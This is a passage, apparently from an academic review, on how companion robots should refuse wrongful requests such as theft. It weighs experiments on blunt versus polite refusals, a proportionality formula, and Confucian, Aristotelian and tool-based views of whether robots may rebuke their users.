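The covert method, however, exposed people to much less persuasive material. About 40 per cent of those assigned to it never encountered the subject, and the passages about it were short. The researchers also measured the effect of the open argument immediately afterwards. The experiment therefore does not show that openness itself made the difference, and opinions about a welfare policy are very different from a decision to steal. Still, users of the covert version were slightly more likely to think it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it.

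Velez and colleagues blame the covert version's failure partly on how rarely the subject came up. A companion robot that refuses a request does not have this problem, because its user has just raised the subject. When the man asks for the forty pounds, the robot can immediately tell him why it won't fetch them.

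## How bluntly a robot should refuse

A robot can refuse a request gently or sharply. Researchers at the Colorado School of Mines have run a series of experiments on which kind of refusal people prefer, and on whether worse requests call for sharper refusals, as the principle of proportionality requires.

### A hint and a wallet

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, showed 58 Americans short videos in which Pepper teaches two students to play Battleship, a board game where each player hides ships from the other. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks Pepper either to give a hint on how to win or to check whether the absent student's wallet has any money in it.

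In the milder of its two replies, Pepper asks whether the student is sure about making such a request. In the other, it rebukes the student: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"

Each participant watched all four combinations of request and reply, in one of four orders. Jackson and colleagues chose this within-subjects design because people find it hard to rate harshness with nothing to compare it to. But seeing the versions one after another makes the differences more noticeable than they would be at home.

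| Request | Mild question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint | About right | Far too harsh, and the robot became less likeable |
| A look in the wallet | Not harsh enough | About right |

The strength of the evidence for these results varies widely. The Bayes factor was about 89,000 for the finding that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint, and 96 for the accompanying drop in likeability. It was only 2.65, which is weak, for the finding that the mild question was too soft for the wallet request. However, *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* (Jackson, Williams and Smith, 2020) reports a similar test on 118 people, with clear evidence that the mild reply was too soft (p < 0.001).

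People did not seem to dislike the robot for being too gentle, though. In the 2019 experiment, its likeability clearly fell only when it rebuked the student who wanted a hint. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of gentleness.

Pepper doesn't say in either reply that it won't open the wallet. The question is especially unclear, because a student who answered "Yes, I'm sure" could reasonably expect Pepper to open it. Viewers who found the question too mild may have wanted a clearer refusal, not necessarily a ruder one.

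### Four ways of saying no

A later pair of experiments included a reply that was both very polite and quite clear. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, invented a story in which Sam and Riley are building an electronic circuit with the help of a "Team Robot". The robot keeps their time and score, and it can look up the codes that each of them needs to collect their pay. While Sam is in the toilet, Riley makes one of four requests:

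- Give me Sam's paycode.
- Take five minutes off our recorded time.
- Agree with me that Sam isn't qualified to do this.
- Pretend not to recognise Sam when he comes back, as a joke.

The 2024 experiment took place in a laboratory with 31 people from an engineering university. For *We Don't Ask Such Things* (2026), Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated it online with 200 people, nearly all North American, who each watched four ten-second videos. On a scale of wrongness from 1 to 7, viewers rated the paycode request 6.52 and the prank 3.57. They thought cheating on the time and insulting Sam were about equally wrong (5.18 and 5.16).

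The robot's four replies follow Brown and Levinson's four strategies. The table gives the average ratings from the online experiment, again out of 7.

| Strategy | The robot's reply | Harshness | Appropriateness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 3.83 | 5.76 | 5.17 |
| Positive politeness | Calls Riley "friend", guesses that Riley is impatient for Sam to return, and asks, "aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 3.18 | 5.24 | 4.63 |
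| Negative politeness | Apologises, and says it has a duty to remind Riley that "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 2.25 | 6.14 | 5.13 |
| Off record | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 3.13 | 5.14 | 4.05 |

The formal apology was the politest reply and also scored highest for appropriateness, though the evidence that it beat the blunt reply there was modest (a Bayes factor of 4.4). The data favoured no difference in effectiveness between the two by about nine to one. The hint and the chummy reply scored lower on both appropriateness and effectiveness. One participant complained that the robot sometimes didn't answer yes or no, and asked how a team member was supposed to know which it meant.

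So a robot can be very polite without weakening its refusal, as long as the refusal is clear. However, the "effectiveness" ratings were only participants' guesses about how likely the reply was to deal with the request. Nobody measured whether a real person in Riley's position would have given up.

The theory also predicts that an off-record hint will be the gentlest reply, since it avoids open criticism, but participants found it harsher than the apology. Mott and colleagues suspect that the robot, a talking head called Furhat, sounded passive-aggressive because it could not produce the light tone a hint needs.

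They also suggest that people find it false when a robot talks as if it were an old friend. Lumer and Buschmeier (2022) describe a similar idea, the "verbal uncanny valley", in which a machine's imitation of human social language makes people uneasy. The online ratings don't support this explanation very well. Participants rated all four replies about equally natural, between 4.58 and 4.91, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one. People may simply want to know whether the answer is no.

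The experiments are also a poor test of friendliness, because the "friendly" reply was sarcastic. Brown and Levinson's positive politeness can be warm, and a warm reply can include a plain refusal. Companion robots depend on warmth far more than a robot that keeps score for a team does, and a solemn reminder of duty might sound cold from a machine that wishes you good morning every day. None of the four replies offered an acceptable alternative, as a constructive refusal would. Other researchers have collected trust ratings for constructive refusals.

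### The wallet request in four styles

Suppose the Battleship player asks Pepper to look in the absent student's wallet. Pepper could refuse in any of these ways:

- Bald on record: "No. That's her wallet, and it's wrong to go through it." This threatens both kinds of face. It tells the player that what he wants is wrong, which damages his wish for approval, and it blocks him without any softening. He cannot mistake it for a yes.
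- Positive politeness: "Are you trying to get us both thrown out, my friend?" The joke and the word "friend" tell him he is still in good standing, which protects his wish for approval. But the question also hints that he is a troublemaker, and he may laugh and ask again because Pepper has not said no.
- Negative politeness: "I'm sorry, but I don't look in people's wallets without their permission." The apology acknowledges that Pepper is getting in his way. Because the rule covers everybody's wallets, it sounds less like an accusation against him. He still learns that Pepper won't do it, and why.
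- Off record: "Well, that's quite a thing to ask." On the surface this hardly threatens his face, because Pepper accuses him of nothing and he can pretend he was joking. If he takes the hint, it may sting more than an open refusal. If he misses it, he will wait for Pepper to open the wallet.

A robot could give a warmer version of the clear refusal, such as "You're doing so well at this game! Let's leave her wallet alone and finish it." This combines praise and a shared aim with an obvious no. In a home it might work better than the formal apology, but none of these experiments tested anything like it.

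### Bounded proportionality

Mott and colleagues had expected people to prefer refusals that were as blunt as the request was serious, with the gentler replies for the prank and the blunt one for the paycode request.

Neither experiment confirmed that the best level of politeness depends on the request. Participants rated the blunt reply as the closest match overall to the wrongness of the request. The data favoured no change in the best match between requests, by about ten to one in the laboratory and about twenty-two to one online.

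Mott and colleagues think their requests may have been too similar to reveal the pattern. All four were verbal, and people might react differently to a loud sneeze or to someone slapping a colleague. The replies may also have been too similar. Online viewers rated even the blunt one 3.83 for harshness on average, slightly on the polite side of the midpoint, so the experiment couldn't show whether a harsh reply would have suited an attempt to get at Sam's pay.

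The researchers proposed "bounded proportionality" instead. Under this policy, a robot still adjusts its harshness to the seriousness of the request, but it always speaks directly, without hints or chummy teasing. It is blunt when somebody could lose money or suffer other material harm, and it apologizes formally when the harm is social or emotional.

Both experiments give good support to the ban on vague replies, but there is much less support for the advice to switch between bluntness and apology. That advice comes mainly from the laboratory, where participants rated bluntness and apology about equally appropriate for the paycode request (5.77 and 5.87) but clearly preferred the apology when Riley insulted Sam (4.45 for bluntness and 5.68 for the apology). Bluntness also looked somewhat more effective in the laboratory against cheating and the paycode request.

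In the larger online experiment, the ranking of the replies no longer seemed to depend on the request. The data favoured no dependence by about eight to one for effectiveness and were inconclusive for appropriateness. Mott and colleagues take this to mean that people prefer bounded proportionality whatever the request, but if the same reply does best every time, the robot doesn't need to vary its reply. A simpler policy would be to refuse clearly and politely in all four cases, and even in the laboratory the blunt reply never beat the apology on appropriateness.

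Participants thought the apology was more polite than Riley deserved, rating it 2.90 on average on a scale where 4 meant that the robot's politeness matched Riley's wrongdoing. They still rated it the most appropriate thing for the robot to say. It seems that people can notice that a robot is being generous to a wrongdoer without thinking it should stop.

### A formula for tact

*Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* sets out how a robot might calculate the right harshness. The value of a reply is the sum of a moral part and a social part:

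Moral part = sum over all listeners of (|a − b| − |a − c|)

Social part = −(sum over all listeners of I × F)

Here a is how serious the wrong is, b is how serious a listener thought it was beforehand, and c is how serious the robot's reply makes it sound. The moral part is therefore larger when the reply corrects a listener's mistaken opinion. F is the face threat of the reply, and I is how much the wrongdoer cares about looking good in front of that listener. The wrongdoer counts as a listener too.

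To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose looking in the wallet is an 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness, but the player thinks it is only a 3. A blunt refusal makes it sound like a 7 and has a face threat of 4. A polite one makes it sound like a 5 and has a face threat of 1. Suppose also that I is 0.5 while the player and the robot are alone.

- Blunt: (5 − 1) − (0.5 × 4) = 2
- Polite: (5 − 3) − (0.5 × 1) = 1.5

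The robot should be blunt. Now suppose the player's grandmother is in the room. She already knows that the request is an 8, and he cares a lot about her opinion, so I is 1 for her. Her presence adds −1 − 4 = −5 to the blunt reply's total, lowering it from 2 to −3, and −3 − 1 = −4 to the polite reply's total, lowering it from 1.5 to −2.5. The robot should now be polite, although the request hasn't changed.

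That result is sensible, but part of the reasoning behind it is odd. The formula assumes that listeners adopt whatever level of seriousness the robot's words convey, so it penalises the polite reply for misleading the grandmother. She is unlikely to think theft less serious because the robot replied politely. The formula also adds moral gains to embarrassment as if they were measured in the same units, though no experiment has established how to weigh one against the other.

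The paper calls its model naive and lists other difficulties. Losing face before 112 people is hardly worse than losing it before 102, but losing it before twelve is much worse than before two. The victim may be glad that the robot spoke up, or may feel that it made them look helpless. A little shame may help a wrongdoer improve, but if designers gave shame too much weight, the robot might look for opportunities to humiliate people.

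The formula also leaves out the robot's uncertainty. Briggs and colleagues think a robot should soften its reply or ask for more information when it isn't sure what the person meant or how bad the act would be. They also distinguish between blaming the act and blaming the person. A robot could say that it would be a bad robot if it looked in the wallet, or that the player is a bad person for asking. Only the second is a full rebuke, and it is much harder to take back if the wallet turns out to be the player's own.

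### Who is refusing whom

Pepper has a narrow waist and a skirt-like base, so viewers of the first wallet experiment may have judged it by standards they apply to women. For the 2020 experiment, Jackson and colleagues used the smaller NAO, called it either Bob or Alice, and gave it a matching voice and blue or pink subtitles. They also varied whether a man or a woman made the request.

Men tended to like the robot Bob more after he rebuked someone, and the robot Alice less after she did. Both men and women found the robot too polite when it refused the man. Women tended to prefer a robot that refused someone of its own apparent gender. The researchers suggest that people expect women to be nice and more readily hold men responsible for their actions.

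These findings are shaky. Dividing the 118 viewers by their own gender and the genders of the robot and the person asking left about 15 people in each of eight groups. The researchers tested many combinations, and for several patterns, including the one about Bob and Alice, direct comparisons found no significant difference between any two groups. They had also predicted that viewers would be less favourable towards a robot that refused a man, and found roughly the opposite.

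Even if the patterns are real, they are a poor guide to design. A robot that was sharper with men, or meeker when it had a woman's voice, might get better ratings by confirming people's prejudices. Williams warns in *Voice in the Machine* that robot designs can reinforce such stereotypes. It would be fairer to give Bob and Alice the same words.

A robot's role may be a better reason to change how it refuses. In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, Wen, Han and Williams showed 120 people videos of a robot in each of these four roles. The robot either refused without a reason or gave one based on the situation, on its role, or on both. As a friend, for example, it refused to help keep a meeting secret from someone called Alex. When it gave no reason, it said only "I cannot hide the information from Alex." When it gave a reason based on its role, it added that Alex was its friend and that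 good friends don't hide things from each other.

No single kind of explanation was best for everyone. Wen and colleagues conclude that a robot needs a fairly detailed idea of the person it is talking to in order to choose an explanation that person will trust and understand. Their example also shows a difficulty with the role of friend. The robot appeals to its friendship with Alex, who would lose out if it complied, but in a shared home it may also be a friend to the person asking.

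How bluntly a robot should refuse may also depend on its rank. Briggs and colleagues expect a sharp refusal to work better when the robot is the person's equal or superior than when it is their subordinate. They also expect short, direct refusals to work best when time is short or somebody could get hurt. Both are reasonable guesses that still need testing. Viewers of the first wallet experiment saw Pepper and the student as near equals, with the student slightly in charge. Most companion robots rank lower than Pepper did, which is another reason for them to be polite, at least in their wording.

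### Onlookers and the person refused

Nearly all these ratings come from people who watched a robot refuse somebody else. The 31 laboratory participants came closer to the real experience of being refused, because they played Riley and made the requests themselves. But a laptop told them what to ask for, and none of them wanted Sam's paycode.

A person who really wants the money has more to lose than a stranger watching a video, and may feel humiliated by a reply that the stranger finds perfectly fair. He might want a softer refusal than onlookers recommend, or he might find the formal apology as annoying as a blunt no. Onlookers' opinions still matter in a home, where relatives may overhear, but they can't show how the user will feel about living with the robot after being refused.

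In 2021, Briggs and colleagues proposed an experiment that would help show how bluntly a robot should refuse, but they did not run it. Some participants would give the robot a bad order while others watched. The researchers would vary whether the robot was the subordinate, equal or superior of the person giving the order, as well as the status of the people watching.

### Whether to tell anybody

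The 200 online participants could also say what else they would want to know before judging the robot. Many of their questions had little to do with its manners. About 20 people raised the recording and sharing of data, and some asked whether the robot would report Riley to a supervisor or tell Sam when he came back. Another 16 were uneasy about how much authority an organisation might give the robot over human workers. One asked whether it had power over the team "like a manager or supervisor".

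Their concern makes sense, because telling someone else about the request can do more damage than any wording of the refusal. If the robot politely declines to take forty pounds from the handbag and then messages the man's mother, he loses far more face than if it had said "No, that's stealing" and told no one. Mott and colleagues therefore suggest that whether a refusal is proportionate depends partly on the robot's power and on who else will hear about the request.

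Some participants wanted the robot to consider a person's history. One thought a harsher reply would be fair if Riley had often asked for such things before. That seems reasonable, but the robot would have to keep a record of everybody's bad requests, which people worried about surveillance would not want in their homes.

One argument for reporting is that the mother can't protect her savings if she doesn't know her son is trying to get them. One participant also thought people would ask for fewer wrong things if they knew the robot was recording them.

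On the other hand, the man has not taken anything yet, and he may have been joking. If a robot reported every dubious remark, people would have to watch what they said at home. Mott and colleagues worry particularly about companion robots for adolescents, who may talk to them about sexuality or mental health without understanding who else could find out. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* likewise warns against robots that police people's behaviour and become surveillance machines.

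For most requests, the robot can avoid both informing on its user and covering up for him. The man with the handbag also asked it not to mention the money to his mother. The robot can answer, "I won't bring it up, but if she asks me, I won't lie to her." He then knows what the robot will do, and his mother can still find out. If a request would put someone in serious danger, the robot should also alert someone who could help. For example, if the man had asked it to crush extra sleeping pills into his mother's tea, refusing would not be enough to keep her safe.

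A robot may also reveal private information by accident. Williams notes that robots can hear nearby conversations and pass on what they learn, and that the risk to privacy is greater if they don't keep track of where information came from. A robot that had stored the fact but not the conversation it came from might tell the mother that her son knows about the forty pounds in her handbag. Williams recommends that users know in advance what a robot records, how long it keeps it and who can see it. In a shared home, everyone who lives there should be told, because the person the robot refuses may not be the one who set it up.

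## The proposal that a robot should rebuke its user as a good friend would

Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, argue that a robot should sometimes blame its user for making a wrong request, even when this is impolite, because a good friend would do the same. They are more interested in how a robot's refusals might affect its user's character over the years than in how people rate a refusal they have just heard.

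Three of the four researchers had worked on the experiments with clarification questions and the wallet. The fourth, Qin Zhu, added the ethics of Confucius (551–479 BCE) and his follower Mencius. The researchers also want to correct a popular belief that Confucians care so much about harmony that they try to please everybody.

### The argument step by step

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People treat talking robots as moral agents, and a robot's reply to a bad request can strengthen or weaken the moral norms of the people around it.
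2. A robot with a lasting place in someone's life has a role there, such as teammate or companion, and roles bring duties.
3. The role of a long-term companion robot is like that of a friend.
4. In Confucian ethics, a good friend remonstrates, which means protesting openly, on seeing a friend about to do wrong.
5. Blame can help the person who receives it to become better.
6. A companion robot must therefore object to wrong requests, and must be willing to rebuke its user where that would help, even at the cost of politeness.

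Zhu and colleagues add that the ability to rebuke should count when people assess how far a robot is a moral agent.

The evidence for the first step is weaker than they suggest, because the computer experiments collected only a few minutes of ratings. The comparison with a friend also needs more support. They point out that robots for children and older people can build long, intimate relationships. But a friend's right to criticise you may depend on more than time spent together, such as your ability to criticise them in return and the fact that they have something to lose by annoying you.

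### Roles, reciprocity and shame

Zhu and colleagues read Confucian ethics as a role ethics, in which people's duties come mainly from their relationships with particular people. A good person, for example, speaks to their mother and their boss in the tone that suits each. The Confucian classics describe five model relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. A designer who followed this approach would begin with the robot's role in the household and then work out what someone who filled that role well would do.

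In Confucian ethics, friends are supposed to be demanding and to help each other improve. Pleasing a friend is wrong if it deprives them of a chance to become more benevolent. Confucius distrusted charm for its own sake, remarking that "a clever tongue and fine appearance are rarely signs of Goodness". Zhu and colleagues also borrow the philosopher JeeLoo Liu's rule that a robot must help people pursue moral improvement and refuse to help with projects that would bring out their bad qualities.

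They expect rebukes to develop two things in the user. One is reciprocity (*shu*), the virtue of not doing to others what you would not want done to you. Liu prefers this negative wording to the Christian "do unto others" because people agree more about what they don't want than about what they do want. A rebuke might lead the man who wants forty pounds from his mother's handbag to imagine how he would feel if someone went through his wallet while he slept.

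The other is the "heart of shame", one of four moral tendencies that Mencius believed everyone is born with. It can grow into the virtue of righteousness. The shame is partly physical, so a person who hears a deserved rebuke may blush, sweat or feel their heart race. Zhu and colleagues think a robot could set off this reaction in someone who has lived with it for a long time. They hope the user will eventually learn to question his own behaviour without the robot's help.

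### When blame is worth giving

A Confucian friend blames people only when the timing is good and the blame is expected to be useful. Zhu and colleagues credit these two conditions to the seventeenth-century philosopher Wang Fuzhi.

Blame works best early, because a slightly selfish desire fades if someone challenges it at once. Confucius saw little point in criticising what was already done. A robot is well placed to blame its user early, because users normally have to ask for its help before it can do anything wrong for them.

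The condition of usefulness is much harder to meet. A friend should blame you only if the blame is likely to make you reflect and improve. To predict that, a robot would need a good idea of what its user believes and feels. Zhu and colleagues cite promising research on both, but much of it concerns simpler abilities, such as detecting what a person is paying attention to or responding to signs of emotion. Predicting whether a rebuke will improve a person's character is much more difficult, even for people who have known him all his life.

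Zhu and colleagues also accept limits on who should receive a rebuke. A polite hint may work better on someone who is already thoughtful. Rank matters too, because a Confucian son should not normally rebuke his father. They think robots will rarely be in the son's position, but Hyodol, the Korean companion doll, talks like a seven-year-old grandchild, so by Confucian standards it should be among the robots least ready to rebuke their owners.

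Strangers raise another difficulty. Confucians believe in "care with distinction", the view that obligations are strongest towards family and friends and weaker towards people further away. A robot would then have less responsibility for a visiting plumber's moral development than for its user's. That is a reasonable basis for lecturing the plumber less, but if he asked for the forty pounds, the robot should refuse him as firmly as it would refuse its user.

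### A tool with an owner

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would reject the comparison with a friend. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that people should think of robots as servants they own, and that this is acceptable because robots are not persons. People design robots, build them and decide their goals, directly or indirectly. On this view, a robot scolds its user because somebody at the company decided that it should, not because it has a moral opinion of its own.

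Bryson worries mainly that talk of moral machines lets people escape responsibility. She describes a train that fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, at a station with no staff to apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport. In the same way, a robot that people regard as a moral agent gives its maker something convenient to blame. She compares this to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib prison for being "bad apples" when the ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command.

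She also worries that people will spend their limited time and attention on machines because machines are less risky company than people. One of her examples is that an owner who has embarrassed himself in front of his robot can simply erase its record of the incident. This is a difficulty for Zhu and colleagues, since a friend's disapproval matters partly because you can't erase it.

However, a tool doesn't have to do everything its owner wants. Bryson says we should talk about "machines operated correctly within the limits we set for them", and a manufacturer can set a limit that rules out taking money from other people's bags. The robot could tell the son, "The company that makes me doesn't let me do that." This would be more honest than acting like a disappointed friend, and the son would know to complain to the company.

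Zhu and colleagues have a partial reply. They argue that even if a robot is only technology, like a bridge or a car, Confucians would still want it to help people live well together, and that it might prompt its user to reflect even though it cannot reflect itself. That seems right, but a diary can also prompt reflection, and nobody thinks it has a friend's duty to rebuke its owner.

A different defence relies on how people perceive robots. Jackson and Williams, in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, distinguish perceived moral agency from perceived social agency. People hold a self-driving car to moral standards although it is not sociable. Kismet, an expressive robot from MIT, is sociable but can do so little that it hardly seems capable of doing right or wrong. A talking companion robot seems to be both a social and a moral agent, so people may take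 its replies as a view about how they should behave, whether or not it really is either kind of agent.

Bryson would want to change the impression that a companion robot is a friend. She thinks that robots should not look human where possible, and that owners should be able to see the program behind the friendly behavior. Makers of companion robots usually do the opposite, because the impression of a friend is much of what they sell. If a company sells a robot as a friend, it shouldn't be able to call the robot a mere tool when it helps with a theft.

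Perceived agency is therefore a good reason to choose the robot's words carefully, but it doesn't give the robot authority to blame people. Jackson and Williams themselves warn that what is best for a person to say may not be best for a robot to say.

### Whether a robot has any business blaming people

You can be in the wrong and still have good reason to tell a critic to mind their own business. Philosophers call the right to blame someone "standing", and hypocrites are the usual example of people who lack it. Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, focuses on meddlers. He imagines a couple, Will and Lizzy, arguing in a shopping mall about whether to buy a luxury. A passer-by, Kate, tells Will to listen to his wife, and Will fairly replies that it is not her business. But if the couple were arguing too loudly, Kate could complain, because they would be disrespecting everyone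 around them.

Ho explains the difference with an account of blame by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this account, you blame someone when you take their action as a sign of something that damages your relationship with them, and see the relationship differently as a result. Ho assumes that robots have no feelings or consciousness, and concludes that they have no such relationships to damage. If its owner sent it shopping, a robot could not properly complain even about the noise. A robot's blame therefore always counts as meddling, though stronger reasons may sometimes favour it.

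A robot also can't take part in what normally follows blame. If a friend rebukes the son, the son can resent the friend, argue, apologise and perhaps be forgiven. Resenting a robot is pointless because it has neither goodwill nor ill will towards him. Ho thinks the son's resentment should be directed at the people who designed or deployed the robot.

One reply is that people have relationships with robots, much as they do with pets. Ho answers that dogs, unlike robots, have emotions and can be loyal. He allows, though, that people may choose to treat a robot as a companion, and compares this to adopting a child, which creates new reasons. A user who has asked for a robot that will challenge him can hardly accuse it of meddling when it does. But he has not agreed to be challenged if his mother bought the robot.

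Kate's case also differs because nobody asked her to do anything, whereas the son has asked the robot to fetch the money. His request makes the theft the robot's business in an ordinary sense. Anyone who receives such a request can refuse it and explain why, without special standing. Ho's argument is more convincing against a robot that comments on things it overhears, such as the son being rude to his mother on the phone.

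The robot could also speak for someone who does have standing and say, "Your mother asked me to keep everyone out of her bag." Ho accepts that people can express their care through a robot, but doubts that this is as good as doing it themselves. In his example, a father buys an excellent care robot instead of looking after his daughter, and she may reasonably feel that he doesn't love her enough. The son might likewise prefer to hear it from his mother.

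Many users may not want a robot to criticise them. Mott and colleagues note that people expect to have more social power over a robot than over a human in the same role, and that many may expect robots to leave rebukes to humans.

### Resistance to moralising

A rebuke can also backfire. In the die-rolling games, a robot's moral advice did not reduce cheating, and people who thought the robot more morally capable cheated more. If they did so because they resented pressure, a rebuke could be worse than advice, since it is more forceful.

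Another reason for caution comes from a study cited in Zhu and colleagues' own review of persuasion research. Kronrod and colleagues (2012) found that direct assertions are more persuasive to people who already agree that an issue is important, while polite language works better on people who are not yet convinced. A blunt word might therefore stop a son who knows that taking his mother's money is wrong but is tempted anyway. It is less likely to persuade a son who thinks of the money as more or less his own, even though he needs moral guidance more.

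The Confucian account of character raises a similar problem, because it suggests that rebukes may work best on the people who need them least. In this account, an exemplary person treats blame as an opportunity to improve, while a petty person looks for faults in others.

A robot can make people notice a wrong in gentler ways. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment by Jung, Martelaro and Hinds (2015) in which a robot responded when one team member was rude to another. Its replies included "Whoa, man, that was inappropriate. Let's stay positive." The robot openly said that something was wrong, but it did so light-heartedly and quickly moved on. This made people more aware of the rudeness and helped the team resolve its conflict.

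*Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reports results suggesting that a robot's appeals to people's roles may work better when people have a chance to reflect on ethical principles. Letting them practise afterwards may also help. A robot meant to improve its user might do better to say less and give him time to think.

### Who chooses the values

If robots' rebukes did work, the people who wrote them would gain influence in other people's homes. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz ask whether users will see a robot as a "suspect tool of more distant authorities" behind its code. A home robot may be working for the person it talks to, for relatives who bought it or for a medical provider, and the user may not know which. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that a robot should sometimes withdraw from a conversation and let the people concerned speak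 for themselves.

Some ordinary people share this concern. When Mott and colleagues asked 200 people what else they would want to know about a robot that refuses requests, 17 mentioned its ability to enforce its designers' norms, and about 15 mentioned its creators' values, intentions and possible biases.

Designers with good intentions can easily build contested values into a robot. In *The Incorporation of Moral-Development Language for Machine-Learning Companion Robots*, Plaisance and Cruz (2019) want companion robots to encourage mature moral thinking in users who may be lonely or depressed. They rely on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. In the early stages, people mainly avoid punishment and look after themselves. Most adults later come to value their group's approval or law and order, and a few go on to reason from universal principles.

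Plaisance and Cruz also report that religious people and political conservatives tend to score low on a standard test based on this theory. A robot designed to raise its user's score could therefore treat many of them as morally immature. Plaisance and Cruz do recognise that someone has to choose the theory, and they expect engineers, policymakers and ethicists to disagree about it.

Confucian roles raise the same problem, because many couples would reject a traditional model of husband and wife. Wen and colleagues propose combining Confucian roles with general moral rules. This would make the robot less dependent on a single tradition, but someone would still have to choose the roles and the rules. Jackson and Williams advise "considerable deliberation" before giving a robot any single moral framework.

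Designers have to choose some values for a robot. Even one that fetches the money is following a policy of putting its user's wishes above the property of his mother, who shares the home. This is a good reason for a robot to refuse to help with theft or violence, which almost everyone condemns, but a much weaker reason for it to criticise a user who swears, eats meat or stops going to church.

### Friends and flatterers

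Greek philosophers reached a similar view of friendship independently of Confucius. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes an obsequious person who praises everything and never objects, just to be pleasant. A flatterer does the same for gain. A quarrelsome person, at the other extreme, objects to everything and doesn't care whom he upsets. The person who gets it right prefers to give pleasure, but won't go along with something shameful or harmful, even if his refusal causes some pain.

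Aristotle's description fits companion robots well. A robot that always agreed with its user would resemble the obsequious person, and a company that made the robot agreeable so that the user keeps paying would have the flatterer's motive. Aristotle says a good companion must object when it matters, but he doesn't say in this passage that the companion must also blame anyone.

Plutarch's essay *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*, written about four centuries later, adds that a clever flatterer can imitate a friend's frankness. The flatterer complains about trifles, such as a bad haircut or a neglected dog, but keeps quiet when the person he is flattering neglects his parents or wastes his money. A robot that nagged the son about leaving his shoes in the hall and then fetched the forty pounds might likewise seem honest, but it would not help his mother.

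Plutarch favoured frank criticism but wanted people to use it carefully. In one story he tells, Pythagoras scolded a pupil harshly in front of others, the young man hanged himself, and Pythagoras never again criticised anyone in company. Plutarch recommends mild words after someone has done wrong, such as calling the act thoughtless. He allows stronger language to stop someone who is about to do wrong, which agrees with what Zhu and colleagues say about timing.

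Both Greek writers assume that a friend wants what is good for you. A robot can say what a friend would say without caring about its user, so the user has less reason to accept harsh treatment from it.

### Prompting reflection instead of blaming

The philosopher Massimiliano Cappuccio and his colleagues also want robots to make people better, but without rebukes. In their approach, virtue-based robotics, dealing with a robot is a chance to develop good habits such as generosity and self-control. In Open Forum's *Negotiating the morality of human-robot relations*, Cappuccio says robots are not always intelligent enough to make the best ethical choice for us, but they can remind, coach and encourage us while we remain responsible for what we do. He compares the technology to a mirror that makes people aware of their own behaviour.

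In the handbag case, such a robot might ask, "How would you feel if she woke up and saw us doing this?" Asking avoids several of the problems with rebukes. The son remains responsible for his choice, as Bryson would want, and the robot doesn't need standing to ask.

The roboticist Mari Velonaki, who worked with Cappuccio, sees an advantage in hearing criticism from a machine. Pepper can detect people who are not wearing masks in public places and ask them to put one on, and she says this wouldn't offend her, though that is only her own impression. Her colleague Eduardo Sandoval thinks social robots are probably the second-best way to cultivate virtue, after human company and ahead of phone apps. The article offers little evidence for this beyond Sandoval's own experience with exercise and meditation apps.

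The approach suits Cappuccio's examples of smoking, alcohol and diet better than it suits theft. If a smoker thinks about his habit and lights another cigarette, he has made a decision about his own life. The son might think about his mother for a moment and then say he would feel fine. But the money is still hers, so the robot needs to refuse as well as ask.

### Whether an objection has to be impolite

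A robot can refuse a request without objecting to it, and it can object without blaming anyone. Suppose a son asks a robot to get money that belongs to his mother. The robot refuses if it says, "I won't get the money." It objects if it adds that the money belongs to his mother. It blames the son only if it tells him he was wrong to ask.

Zhu and colleagues' concern for shared norms is a good reason for a robot to object openly, because a refusal alone doesn't mention the norm. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues provide some support for this in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*. They wrote nine commands in which a person tells a NAO robot to push, drop or throw a cup at a woman called Gabbie. The cup is empty or contains water or hot coffee, so the commands differ in how wrong they are and how hard they would be for the robot to carry out. Participants chose the reply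 they preferred. The results suggest that a robot should consistently give the moral reason for refusing, even when it also has a practical one. A robot that couldn't open the clasp on the handbag should therefore still say that the money isn't the son's to take.

An objection like this can be courteous. Mott and colleagues tested a formal apology that still stated a rule of the team, and people rated it about as effective as the blunt refusal. Its wording is close to what role ethics recommends, since it appeals to what team members owe one another. It also implies some blame, because the robot tells the person that he has asked for something the team does not ask for.

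Zhu and colleagues could fairly reply that these ratings concern a single request, while they are interested in character. A proper test would follow people for months and compare how many wrong requests they made to a robot that rebuked them and to one that refused politely. No such experiment seems to exist, so blame may still do some good that politeness cannot.

They could also say that any objection is impolite in one sense. They cite research by Kádár and Márquez-Reiter on bystanders who step in when one person mistreats another. People are expected to mind their own business, and the wrongdoer often appeals to that norm in his defence. A bystander who speaks up breaks it, however gently he does so. A robot that objects to theft may have to be impolite in this sense, but that is no reason for it to be harsh.

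Confucius himself seems to have preferred tact. In a passage of the *Analects* that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss, his disciple Zigong asks how to treat friends. Confucius tells him to advise them loyally and guide them skilfully, but to stop if they won't listen, so that he doesn't disgrace himself. A companion robot could follow this advice by refusing to take the forty pounds from the handbag, explaining why once, and then dropping the subject.

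## A simulated robot that learns when to refuse

A robot has to decide whether to refuse before it can choose between an apology and a rebuke. In most of the experiments so far, researchers made that decision in advance and scripted the reply. A companion robot would have to decide for itself, often about requests that nobody planned for.

### Five conditions for obeying an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, set out the five conditions that came up earlier with the tower of cans. An ordinary day at home could produce a failure of each one:

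- Knowledge: The user asks for a soufflé, and the robot doesn't know how to make one.
- Capacity: He asks it to carry the sofa upstairs, and its arms are too weak.
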